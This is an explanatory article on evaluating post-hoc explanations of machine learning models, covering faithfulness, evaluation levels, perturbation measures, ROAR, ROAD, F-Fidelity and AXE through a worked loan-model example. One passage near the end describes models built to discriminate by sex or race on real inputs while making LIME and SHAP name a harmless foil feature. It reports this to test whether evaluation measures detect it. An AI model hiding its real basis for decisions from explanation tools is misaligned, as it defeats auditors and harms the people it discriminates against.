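# How to evaluate post-hoc explanations of machine learning models

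## What a post-hoc explanation is and what makes one good

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine learning model's output, produced after training by a separate method or by the model itself. People use these explanations because many of the most accurate models are black boxes, meaning that nobody can directly follow how they arrive at the outputs we observe. The most common case is a deep neural network, which passes its input through millions of learned numbers. The field that studies these explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. When the stakes are high, some researchers prefer models simple enough to read, such as short rule lists.

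In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) say that a model needs no explanation where its errors do little harm or where long use has shown that it works, and they mention sorting post by postal code as an example. They say explanation is needed where people cannot write down everything they want from a model. For example, a lender may want its model not to discriminate unfairly but be unable to list every form that unfair discrimination could take. An explanation then lets the lender inspect the model's reasons, provided it gives the real ones.

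### A loan model

Take an invented lender whose model computes a score s for the case against each applicant:

s = 0.05 + 0.80 (if income is low OR debt is high) + 0.15 (if credit history is short)

The lender denies the loan when s is above 0.5. One applicant has all three faults and scores 1.00. Many explanation methods need a reference input, whose values replace those of any feature the method "removes". Here the reference input is an applicant with none of the faults, who scores 0.05. With three yes-or-no features, there are only eight possible inputs.

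| Income | Debt | Credit history | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | high | short | 1.00 | deny |
| low | high | long | 0.85 | deny |
| low | low | short | 1.00 | deny |
| low | low | long | 0.85 | deny |
| adequate | high | short | 1.00 | deny |
| adequate | high | long | 0.85 | deny |
| adequate | low | short | 0.20 | approve |
| adequate | low | long | 0.05 | approve |

Because of the "or", an applicant who fixes only income or only debt still scores 1.00. Fixing both lowers the score to 0.20 and gets the applicant the loan. Credit history changes the score by 0.15 in every case but never changes a decision. This model is small enough to understand without an explanation, so it is useful for checking explanations against the truth.

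### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution, the most common kind of post-hoc explanation, gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to the output. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method. It found feature scores in 27% of them and heatmaps, which lay such scores over an image or a text, in 21%.

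Three methods of computing attributions are very common. LIME (Ribeiro et al., 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) samples inputs near the one being explained, runs the model on them, fits a simple linear model to the results and uses its coefficients as the attributions. Gradient saliency (Simonyan et al., 2013, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*) takes the derivative of the output with respect to each part of the input, so a pixel counts as important if a tiny change to it would change the score a lot. SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*) uses Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be added.

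These methods do not all agree on the loan model. Shapley values divide the 0.95 difference between the applicant's score and the reference score into 0.40 for income, 0.40 for debt and 0.15 for history. A simplified LIME, which fits a linear model to all eight rows with equal weights, gives the same three numbers. The gradient is zero for every feature, since one more pound of income doesn't change the score unless it moves the applicant from "low" to "adequate".

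A rationale names the features that mattered and gives no numbers. The term is common in work on language. *ERASER* (2019), a set of test data for models that classify or answer questions about text, defines rationales as snippets that support an output. For the loan applicant, "low income" alone would be a sufficient rationale, since an applicant with low income and no other fault scores 0.85. "High debt" alone would also be sufficient.

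A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would have received a different output. In this case, it is an applicant with adequate income, low debt and the same short history. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed it for people subject to automated decisions, who may want to understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time.

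Other explanations point to examples, such as a typical member of a class or a past applicant with the same record whom the lender also refused. Natural-language explanations give the reasons in sentences, which may come from the model itself or from a second model trained to write them. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, exclude from this category sentences made by filling in a template from an attribution, and advise testing the underlying attribution instead. They also recognise explanations in terms of higher-level concepts, such as a visual pattern, and surrogates, which are readable models fitted to imitate the black box.

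### True, convincing, useful

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour. Plausibility is how convincing or sensible the explanation looks to a person. An explanation is useful if it helps someone do something, such as find a bug, win an appeal or get a loan. An explanation can have any of these qualities without the others.

In the table, the length of an applicant's credit history never changes the decision. Suppose the lender still writes that it refused the application because of a short credit history. Most loan officers would accept that explanation, because lenders do worry about short histories. But an applicant who believes it and waits two years for a longer record will score 0.85 and be refused again.

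Now suppose the letter says that paying off the debt alone would have made no difference. This is true of the model, but it looks like a clerical error because people expect a lender to care about debt.

Advice can work even when it is false. A lender might tell an applicant that approval requires more income, less debt and a longer history. An applicant who manages all three gets the loan, with a score of 0.05, but the claim about history is false because the changes to income and debt would have been enough. Even the accurate version is little use to someone who has no way of earning more. This last problem also occurs outside lending. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) points to a growing number of studies in which explanations gave doctors and teachers nothing they could act on.

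Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made the standard case for distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge has no reason to doubt it. Methods that learn to write explanations by imitating human ones are especially at risk of producing such explanations, since their training rewards sounding right. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

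Jacovi and Goldberg also use a fictional case to argue that an explanation can be helpful without being faithful. A system highlights parts of a text to explain its answers. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the silly ones, and their decisions improve. The highlights help because their appearance correlates with whether the model is right, even though they have nothing to do with how it reached its answers.

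Inspecting explanations by eye has another weakness, which Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate with heatmaps. When an explanation looks odd, either the explanation method has failed or the model really does reason oddly, and inspection alone isn't enough to tell which. The loan officer who reads that paying off the debt makes no difference faces this problem, and could miss a real quirk of the model by dismissing the explanation.

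Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is shorter than the model, so it leaves something out, and for some inputs it will be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think it unproductive to keep showing by counterexample that one method after another is "not faithful". They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. For example, the linear fit to the loan model is 0.25, plus 0.40 for low income, 0.40 for high debt and 0.15 for short history. It gets the decision right in all eight rows but the score wrong by exactly 0.20 in each. It also implies that repairing income alone would lower the applicant's score by 0.40, when it would actually leave the score unchanged. Whether the fit is faithful enough depends on whether someone wants to use it to predict decisions or to change one.

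A harder problem is that Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness by the model's "reasoning process", so a faithful explanation must do more than match the model's behaviour. One version of the loan model could check income first and look up debt only if income is adequate, while another could check debt first. The two versions give identical scores in every row, but for the applicant with all three faults, the first never looks up debt and the second never looks up income. No test that only compares inputs with outputs can tell them apart. Much of the literature avoids this problem by assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg state this assumption explicitly but do not endorse it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because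 the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by how close they come to real use, and most later work follows them. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. The lender could have half its loan officers review past refusals with explanations and half without, then count how many wrongful refusals each group caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by people help with the same task. Experts' time is expensive and the experiments are hard to design well. The result directly tests whether the explanation serves its purpose, but it holds only for that task and those users.

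Human-grounded evaluation uses simplified tasks, usually with lay people, who are cheaper and easier to recruit. In the simplest version, participants choose the better of two explanations, which measures plausibility. In forward simulation, they predict the model's output from an input and an explanation. Suppose a participant has seen the attributions of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.15 and must predict the decision for an applicant whose only problem is high debt. Adding 0.40 to the reference score of 0.05 gives 0.45, just under the threshold, so the participant predicts approval. The model actually scores this applicant 0.85 and denies the loan. In a third task, participants identify what would have to change for the model to give a different output. These experiments can establish whether people understand an explanation in general, but not whether it would help a loan officer who has many applications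 to process in a day.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It uses a computed measure as a proxy for quality, such as the number of features in the explanation or the change in the model's output when an evaluator deletes the features the explanation ranks highest. These measures cost little, and evaluators can use them to compare thousands of variants of a method in the time one user study takes. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend them especially where experiments with people have already validated the kind of model, but also for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical.

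Computed measures can be a poor substitute for testing explanations with people. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) collected 3,735 instances of people working with AI predictions and Shapley-value explanations, and found that common computed measures failed to align with the outcomes of people's decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim recognized this problem in 2017 and proposed filling in a large matrix, with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. Researchers could then use the matrix to learn what predicts success. They conceded that this would be expensive, since each cell needs its own experiment in a real application.

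Tests with real users are the top level, but they are not the best evidence for everything. Jacovi and Goldberg's highlighting system would pass an application-grounded test even though its explanations are fabricated. They conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who could judge it would already understand the model and need no explanation. Nauta and colleagues add that user studies favour simple explanations close to what users already expect. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, comparing an untested explanation to a signal sent into a void, since nobody has confirmed that it arrived. These positions are more compatible than they seem, because showing that an explanation is useful requires people, but their sense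 that it is right doesn't show that it is true. Forward simulation fits both positions, since participants make predictions and the experimenter checks them against the model without relying on participants' opinions of the explanation.

### Criteria in use

Nauta and colleagues break the quality of an explanation into twelve properties, the Co-12. They call faithfulness "correctness" and plausibility "coherence", which they define as agreement with prior knowledge and beliefs. Completeness is how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers. "Low income counts against applicants" is correct about the loan model but far from complete. Making an explanation more complete tends to make it longer, which reduces its compactness, another of the twelve properties.

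Consistency requires identical inputs to receive identical explanations, which a method that samples at random, as LIME does, can fail to deliver. Continuity requires similar inputs to receive similar explanations. Both are forms of stability: how little an explanation changes when the input, the random seed or the choice among equally good models changes slightly. Context, the property nearest to usefulness, is how far the explanation serves the needs of the person who receives it. The other five are:

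- contrastivity: whether the explanation accounts for this outcome as against another one
- covariate complexity: whether it uses features that people understand
- composition: its format and organisation
- confidence: whether it includes probabilities, and accurate ones
- controllability: whether the user can correct it or interact with it

Dembinsky and colleagues published the more recent inventory in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They looked for every computed measure of explanation quality, kept 362 publications that proposed one, and merged more than 400 measures into 41 groups. Their list has seven criteria: fidelity (their word for faithfulness), plausibility, parsimony, continuity, consistency, coverage (whether every case gets an explanation) and efficiency. They combine correctness and completeness into one criterion, arguing that an explanation that omits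 a key feature misrepresents the model just as one with a false feature does. They leave out composition, controllability and confidence, which they treat as matters of presentation or as extra information, and context, because they hold that no computation can determine what a particular user needs.

The two reviews disagree in substance on whether two models with the same outputs should receive the same explanation. Nauta and colleagues require this as part of consistency, at least for methods that see only inputs and outputs. Dembinsky and colleagues reject the idea that different models should share an explanation, because models can reach the same prediction by different routes, as the two versions of the loan program do. The requirement is right for someone who wants an account of a model's behaviour, but not for someone who wants to know how the model reaches its predictions internally.

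Fidelity has received the most attention. Of the 41 groups of measures, 18 assess it directly and 3 in part, compared with 12 for plausibility and 2 for consistency. Researchers still don't agree on how to measure it, and few of the measures come with a threshold for a "good" score, so Dembinsky and colleagues advise evaluators to use several and to compare each result with the score of a random explanation. Coverage also varies by type of explanation. Published work directly supports 25 groups of measures for feature attributions but only 2 for natural-language explanations.

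Evaluators also use the same term for different properties. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues compared earlier taxonomies in *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data* (2024). They found that "completeness" meant the number of cases an explanation covers in one taxonomy and the amount of model behaviour it describes in another. In one taxonomy, "faithfulness" meant agreement with prior knowledge, which is close to the opposite of its usual meaning. Readers therefore need to know what the evaluators computed before they can interpret a reported score.

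### What researchers have actually done

For years, researchers commonly supported their explanation methods by printing a few explanations that looked sensible. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 and found that 33% offered only such anecdotes. Some 58% included a quantitative evaluation and 22% a user study. Domain experts took part in 23% of those user studies, or about one paper in twenty overall. The share of papers relying on anecdotes alone fell over the period, while the share with user studies stayed near a fifth. An earlier survey of contrastive explanations, cited in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), similarly found that 21% of approaches had support from experiments with people.

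Suh and colleagues found a far lower figure. Of the 18,254 papers on explainable AI they found in the Scopus database, 253 had a title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people. They read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, included a human study of some kind.

That percentage is best treated as a lower bound. The search looked for words such as "human" or "user" next to words such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "feedback", but not "study", so it would have missed a paper whose abstract mentions only a "user study". The total also includes any paper with the right keywords, whether or not it introduced an explanation method. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are imprecise but reply that even a tenfold undercount would leave the figure at 7%. Their findings about the 128 papers are harder to dispute. Thirteen did not report how many people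 took part. Many relied on questions such as whether the participant thought the method was explainable, yes or no, or asked for a comparison with a plainly worse alternative.

The computed evaluations were narrow too. Among the papers in Nauta and colleagues' review that introduced a method and measured its quality, the largest group, 73 papers, tested only one of the twelve properties, most often coherence, or whether the explanations looked right.

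## Testing faithfulness by changing the inputs

If a model's output depends on a feature, taking that feature away should change the output. Most computed tests of faithfulness rest on this idea and follow the same steps:

1. Pick the features that the explanation marks as important. A rationale names them outright. For an attribution, the evaluator takes the k features with the highest numbers.
2. Remove those features from the input, or replace their values with those of a reference input.
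3. Run the model on the changed input.
4. Compare the new score with the original one.
5. Repeat for many inputs and average the results.

Some tests reverse step 2, keeping the important features and removing everything else. Both versions work on any black-box model because the evaluator only needs to run it.

Evaluators have to decide what "removing" an input means. They can delete words from a text, but a loan model needs some value for income. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common substitutes: zeros, the average of the data, an example from the training data, or something suited to the medium, such as a blurred copy of an image. The choice can change the result. In the loan model, replacing the applicant's short credit history with the reference applicant's long one lowers the score by 0.15. If the reference applicant also had a short history,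 the replacement would change nothing, and credit history would look irrelevant.

### Measures for rationales

*ERASER* introduced two standard measures for rationales. Write s(x) for the model's score on the original input and R for the set of features in the rationale. Then:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

A high comprehensiveness is good, because it means that the model's score depended on the features in the rationale. A low sufficiency is good, because it means that those features support the score on their own. Here are both measures for the applicant with all three faults, who scores 1.00:

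| Rationale | Score with only these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without these | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low income | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0 |
| short history | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| low income, high debt | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| low income, short history | 1.00 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

"Low income" is a much better rationale than "short history" when they are ranked by sufficiency. It is worse when they are ranked by comprehensiveness, because the applicant's high debt keeps the score at 1.00 after low income is removed. The rankings also differ for the two-feature rationales. "Low income, short history" has a perfect sufficiency of 0, but "low income, high debt" has a much higher comprehensiveness.

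### Measures for attributions

An attribution gives numbers, so an evaluator can test it more strictly. Yeh and colleagues proposed a measure called infidelity, which treats the attribution as a prediction of how much the score will change. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write it as:

infidelity = average over I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

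φ is the list of attributions, and I is a list of amounts to subtract from the features. Multiplying each attribution by the amount subtracted from its feature and adding up the results gives φ·I, the predicted drop in the score. The part in square brackets is the actual drop. Lower infidelity is better.

Suppose the evaluator codes each fault in the loan model as 1 and its absence as 0, so that removing a fault subtracts 1. The attribution (0.40, 0.40, 0.15), for income, debt and history, predicts drops of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.15 when the evaluator removes one fault at a time. The actual drops are 0, 0 and 0.15. The squared errors are 0.16, 0.16 and 0, so the infidelity, which is their average, is about 0.107. The attribution (0, 0, 0.15) predicts all three drops correctly and has an infidelity of 0.

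That perfect score is misleading. Removing low income and high debt together lowers the model's score by 0.80, but (0, 0, 0.15) predicts no fall. The Shapley attribution, (0.40, 0.40, 0.15), predicts this drop exactly. Its average infidelity over all seven ways of removing one, two or three faults is 0.091, compared with 0.183 for (0, 0, 0.15), so the ranking reverses.

Faithfulness correlation, from Bhatt and colleagues, asks for less. The attributions need only rise and fall with the actual changes, and need not match them in size. The evaluator fixes a number n, draws random sets S of n features, and computes:

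faithfulness correlation = correlation between s(x) − s(x without S) and the sum of φ over S

When n = 1, the Shapley attribution has a correlation of −1 on the loan model, the worst possible result, because the only fault whose removal lowers the score has the smallest attribution. When n = 2, its correlation is +1. The attribution (0, 0, 0.15) has a correlation of +1 when n = 1 and −1 when n = 2. A faithfulness correlation therefore means very little unless the set size n is also reported.

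Deletion and insertion curves test only the order of the features. For a deletion curve, the evaluator removes the top-ranked feature, then the top two, and so on, and plots the score at each step. A good ranking makes the score fall early. One common summary is the average drop over L steps:

average drop = 1/(L + 1) × the sum, for k from 0 to L, of [s(x) − s(x without the top k features)]

Samek and colleagues developed this version for heatmaps, replacing square regions of an image with random values, most important regions first. The evaluator builds an insertion curve by starting from an uninformative input, such as a blurred copy of the image, and restoring the highest-ranked features first. A good ranking makes the score rise early, so a larger area under the curve is better.

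The prediction gap measures, PGI and PGU, change features by random amounts. PGI perturbs the important features and PGU perturbs the unimportant ones:

PGI = average of |s(x) − s(x′)|, where x′ is x with random changes to the top k features

PGU = average of |s(x) − s(x′)|, where x′ is x with random changes to all the other features

A high PGI and a low PGU are good. For the loan model, suppose that each perturbed fault disappears half the time, and let k = 1. The table compares the two attributions on every measure. Ties go to income, so income is the top feature in the Shapley attribution, which scores it equally with debt.

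| Measure | (0.40, 0.40, 0.15) | (0, 0, 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, one fault removed (lower is better) | 0.107 | 0 |
| Infidelity, all seven removals (lower is better) | 0.091 | 0.183 |
| Faithfulness correlation, n = 1 (higher is better) | −1 | +1 |
| Faithfulness correlation, n = 2 (higher is better) | +1 | −1 |
| Deletion, average drop (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Insertion, average score (higher is better) | 0.69 | 0.56 |
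| PGI, k = 1 (higher is better) | 0 | 0.075 |
| PGU, k = 1 (lower is better) | 0.075 | 0.20 |

The attribution (0, 0, 0.15) scores better whenever the test changes one feature at a time, because such a test never produces an input where both income and debt are satisfactory. The same limitation applies to tests of real models whenever two features can substitute for each other. Shanklin and colleagues also use an invented four-feature model to prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each contradict the other two.

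Faithfulness scores can depend on the dataset as well as the measure. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested three explanation methods on 32 datasets: LIME, a sampling version of SHAP, and feature ablation, which scores each feature by removing it. Their faithfulness measures included a deletion test, but their toolkit supported it only for images, so they had to reformat each table row as an image with one pixel per feature. They found that more accurate models did not always have better explanations, and that explanation quality seemed to depend mainly on the complexity of the dataset and the distribution of its features. It would therefore be risky to compare faithfulness scores from different datasets.

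### When removal makes the input strange

All these measures assume that a lower score after removal means the model was using the removed features. The main objection is that removal often creates off-distribution inputs, on which a model may behave erratically. The loan model avoids this problem because all eight rows are ordinary applicants. But a real lender's model might take fifty features, and setting income to zero while leaving a large mortgage and regular savings in place would describe a person unlike anyone in the training data. The score could change because the application is so unusual, even if income didn't matter to the original decision.

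Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their ResNet-50, a common image classifier, correctly labelled 76.68% of the test photographs in the ImageNet collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New models trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%.

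The original model's accuracy had fallen by 76 percentage points, but the accuracy of a model trained on damaged photographs fell by only 13. Most of the original drop must have come from the images being unfamiliar to the model, since the remaining pixels still held enough information to classify most of them. A deletion test on the original model would have made even these randomly chosen pixels look important.

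### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues addressed this problem by making retraining part of the test, in a method they called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). The evaluator computes an attribution for every image in the training and test sets, replaces the highest-scoring pixels in each image with the average colour, trains a new model on the altered training set and measures its accuracy on the altered test set. The altered test images now resemble those the model was trained on. If its accuracy still falls sharply, the attribution must have picked out pixels with information that the rest of the image could not replace.

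"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested 18 attribution methods on three image collections, removing 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels and training five models each time. For comparison, it also removed pixels chosen at random or by a simple edge detector. Neither baseline uses the model, so any method that does should beat both.

Removing the pixels ranked highest by three well-known methods damaged the retrained model's accuracy no more than removing random pixels, and usually less. The methods were the plain gradient; Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one; and Guided Backpropagation, which blocks negative values in the gradient calculation. Without retraining, all three had appeared to work. SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions for several noisy copies of an image, did no better. Its variants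 SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the attributions before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, beat random removal by a wide margin.

Hooker and colleagues also checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative about the label. They removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, so a completely wrong ranking scored well. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 were gone.

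The artificial data also show that retraining can hide a model's reliance on some features. All 16 features contain the same random noise, and a linear model fitted to them gives weight to the 12 uninformative features because they help it cancel that noise in the other four. After those 12 are removed, a retrained model can do most of this cancelling with the remaining four, so its accuracy hardly changes. ROAR measures which features hold information that other features can't supply, and these can differ from the features the original model uses.

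Suppose a lending model uses only income, and applicants with low incomes nearly always have high debts. If an evaluator removes income and retrains, the new model can learn to use debt and do almost as well. ROAR would then show income as unimportant, even though the original model uses nothing else. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they are testing a different model from the one they set out to explain, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed. They advise blanking out, before retraining, any inputs the original model is known to ignore, but someone testing a black box seldom knows which inputs those are.

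ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues' design needed 1,350 training runs for the 18 methods. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared only eight methods, at five levels of removal with three runs each, but ImageNet still required too much computation, so it used CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images.

ROAR scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to the model. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reported that the two methods with the best ROAR results produced smooth maps. When the researchers blurred the maps from their own method, its results became similar to theirs. Song, Cha and Seo argued in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) that blurring a map cannot add information about the model, because it uses only the map. Yet they found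 that such processing could often raise ROAR scores, and that blurriness was linked to good scores on three image datasets.

One likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble one another. A retrained model can recover much of the information in scattered missing pixels from the pixels around them, but less of the information in a large missing patch. Hooker and colleagues observed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the less successful methods removed pixels spread over the image. Some of the advantage of those two methods may therefore come from the shape of the regions they remove.

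### Filling the gaps more naturally

Another flaw of retraining is that the new model can learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out early on. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give the example of a classifier that has to predict whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, so the evaluator blanks out the left side of some images and the right side of others. The retrained model can infer the answer from the position of the blank area, so its accuracy stays high and the good attribution gets a bad score.

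Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on masks alone. A mask records which pixels an attribution method would remove and contains no colours. On CIFAR-10, the classifier reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from one method, compared with 85% for a classifier trained on the full images.

They describe the leak with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A tells us about B. Let C be the correct class, M the mask and x′ the image after removal and filling-in. Then:

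I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information about the class that a retrained model can get from the altered image, which determines the model's accuracy. The evaluator wants to measure only I(C; x′ | M), the information in the pixels themselves. I(C; M) is the information in the mask. The subtracted term, I(C; M | x′), is the information the mask adds once the altered image is known. If every removed pixel has the same grey value, anyone who sees the image can reconstruct the mask, so the subtracted term is zero and nothing offsets the information in the mask.

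The remedy is to fill the gaps so that the mask is hard to detect. Rong and colleagues set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share a side with it and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where several neighbouring pixels are missing, they solve the equations together. They then add a little random noise so that a model can't recognise the pattern. They call the test ROAD, for RemOve And Debias.

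The experiment ranked eight attribution methods under two orders of pixel removal. Removing the most important pixels first should reduce accuracy quickly, and removing the least important first should reduce it slowly, so the two orders should rank the methods in roughly the same way. With grey filling, the two rankings were almost unrelated. Their rank correlation was −0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One method came last among four in one order of removal and first in the other. With the new filling, the correlations rose to 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without.

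Better filling also made retraining largely unnecessary. The correlation between method rankings with and without retraining was 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were removed first, up from 0.15 and 0.09 with grey filling. Evaluating one method without retraining took about 33 seconds, compared with about 65 minutes for ROAR. Skipping retraining also means the evaluator is testing the original model rather than a retrained one.

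ROAD works because a pixel usually looks like its neighbours. An applicant's income has no neighbouring values, so a lender would need to fill it in another way, such as estimating it from the rest of the application. That estimate could restore much of the information the evaluator meant to remove. ROAD also doesn't solve the problem of blurry maps, since Song and colleagues found the same pattern when they used it. A correlation of about 0.6 still leaves considerable disagreement between the two orders of removal. Rong and colleagues think some of this disagreement may be legitimate, since a method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels without being equally good at finding important ones.

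### Teaching the model to handle gaps

Another way to make damaged inputs less strange to the model is to fine-tune it, which means continuing its training briefly. *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the model on inputs with randomly masked parts, then runs the removal test on the fine-tuned model. Because the training masks are random, their positions contain no information about the correct class. The same fine-tuned model can also be used to test every explanation method, whereas ROAR needs new models for each.

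The F-Fidelity paper tested its measure by adding more and more random errors to an explanation method, which produced a series of explanations whose correct order was known in advance. On images, text and time series, the F-Fidelity scores matched that order better than existing measures did. This check is useful but limited, because telling a good explanation from a noisier copy of itself is easier than choosing between two methods that make different kinds of mistake.

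F-Fidelity can also estimate how many features belong in a correct explanation. As the evaluator masks more features, the score stays level and then jumps, and the length of the level stretches depends on the size of the correct explanation. The estimate works only if the explanation method is faithful.

Fine-tuning changes the model, so the evaluator is again testing a different model from the one in use, though probably a more similar one than ROAR's. This isn't a problem if people also use the fine-tuned model. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) took this approach with RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. After fine-tuning with masks, the model performed as well as before on all 16 datasets tested, and a statistical test confirmed that masked inputs were no longer off-distribution for it. A lender could fine-tune its own model this way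 before using it, but this isn't possible for an outside auditor who can only query the finished model.

### Testing without removing anything

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, avoid strange inputs by not creating any. They argue that a score for an explanation should depend on the particular input and the particular model, and that it should not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. Their method, AXE, asks how well the features that an explanation ranks highest predict the model's output. For each input, the evaluator:

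1. takes the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring plus and minus signs
2. finds the k real examples that are most similar to the input on those features alone
3. predicts the model's output for the input from its outputs for those k examples
4. checks the prediction against the model's actual output

The AXE score is the share of correct predictions. Every output in the calculation belongs to a real example.

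Rawal and colleagues compare AXE with PGI on an invented model that outputs 1 when feature X1 is above zero and ignores feature X2. The data form four clusters, each centred two units from the boundary. With small random changes, PGI is zero for both features because no change to X1 crosses the boundary. With larger changes, PGI can identify X1, but many of the altered points fall where there are no real data. AXE scores an explanation that names X1 at about 1.0 and one that names X2 at about 0.5.

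Rawal and colleagues also tested the measures in a case where someone is trying to deceive the evaluator. An earlier attack had shown how to build a model that discriminates on real inputs but not on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP creates, so the explanation points to a harmless "foil" feature. They used such models for credit and criminal justice, with decisions based on sex or race, and checked whether each measure scored explanations naming the protected feature higher than explanations naming a foil. PGU failed in 7 of 10 settings, PGI failed in 3, and AXE succeeded in all 10. In one credit setting, AXE scored the true explanation 1.00 and the foil 0.68, while PGI scored them 0.032 and 0.148. PGI and PGU are vulnerable because they query the model on artificial inputs much like those that LIME and SHAP use.

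However, an evaluator should compare any AXE score with the score from always guessing the most common output. Suppose the lender has equally many past applicants in each of the eight rows of the loan table, and every explanation lists credit history as the top feature. Three-quarters of the past applicants with a short history were refused, and so were three-quarters of those with a long one. AXE would therefore predict a refusal every time and be right for six of the eight rows, a score of 75% for a feature that never changes a decision.

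A more serious objection is that a feature can predict the model's output even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose that applicants with low incomes nearly all live in one district, and that the lender's model uses income but not addresses. An explanation that attributes the model's decisions to district could score almost as well on AXE as one that attributes them to income. Rawal and colleagues chose to measure predictiveness because studies with users suggest that explanations are useful when they help people predict what a model will do. But an auditor who needs to know whether the model uses addresses would still have to change the address on some realistic applications and see whether the model's output changes.

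## Testing explanations on models whose workings are known

Evaluators rarely know the right explanation of a model's output, because finding it would require understanding the model's internal reasoning. They can instead test explanation methods on models they have built or altered themselves. Anyone who has the formula for the loan model can check whether a claim about it is true. With a large network, an evaluator can erase what the model has learned and check whether its explanations change, or plant a piece of evidence for the model to learn and check whether the explanations include it.

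### Scrambling what the model has learned

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers it uses to combine its inputs. If an evaluator replaces the weights with random numbers and the explanation stays the same, the explanation can't have depended on what the model learned.

Suppose the lender swaps the two weights in the loan model, so that "low income or high debt" adds 0.15 to the score and a short credit history adds 0.80. For the applicant with all three faults, the Shapley attribution changes from (0.40, 0.40, 0.15) to (0.075, 0.075, 0.80), so it passes the test. Letters that give credit history as the reason under both models fail, even though they happen to be right about the second model.

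In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two tests of this kind for image classifiers. In the first, they randomised a trained network's weights step by step, from the output layer back to the input, and compared the new heatmap with the original at each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3 trained on ImageNet. They also randomised one layer at a time while keeping the trained weights in the others.

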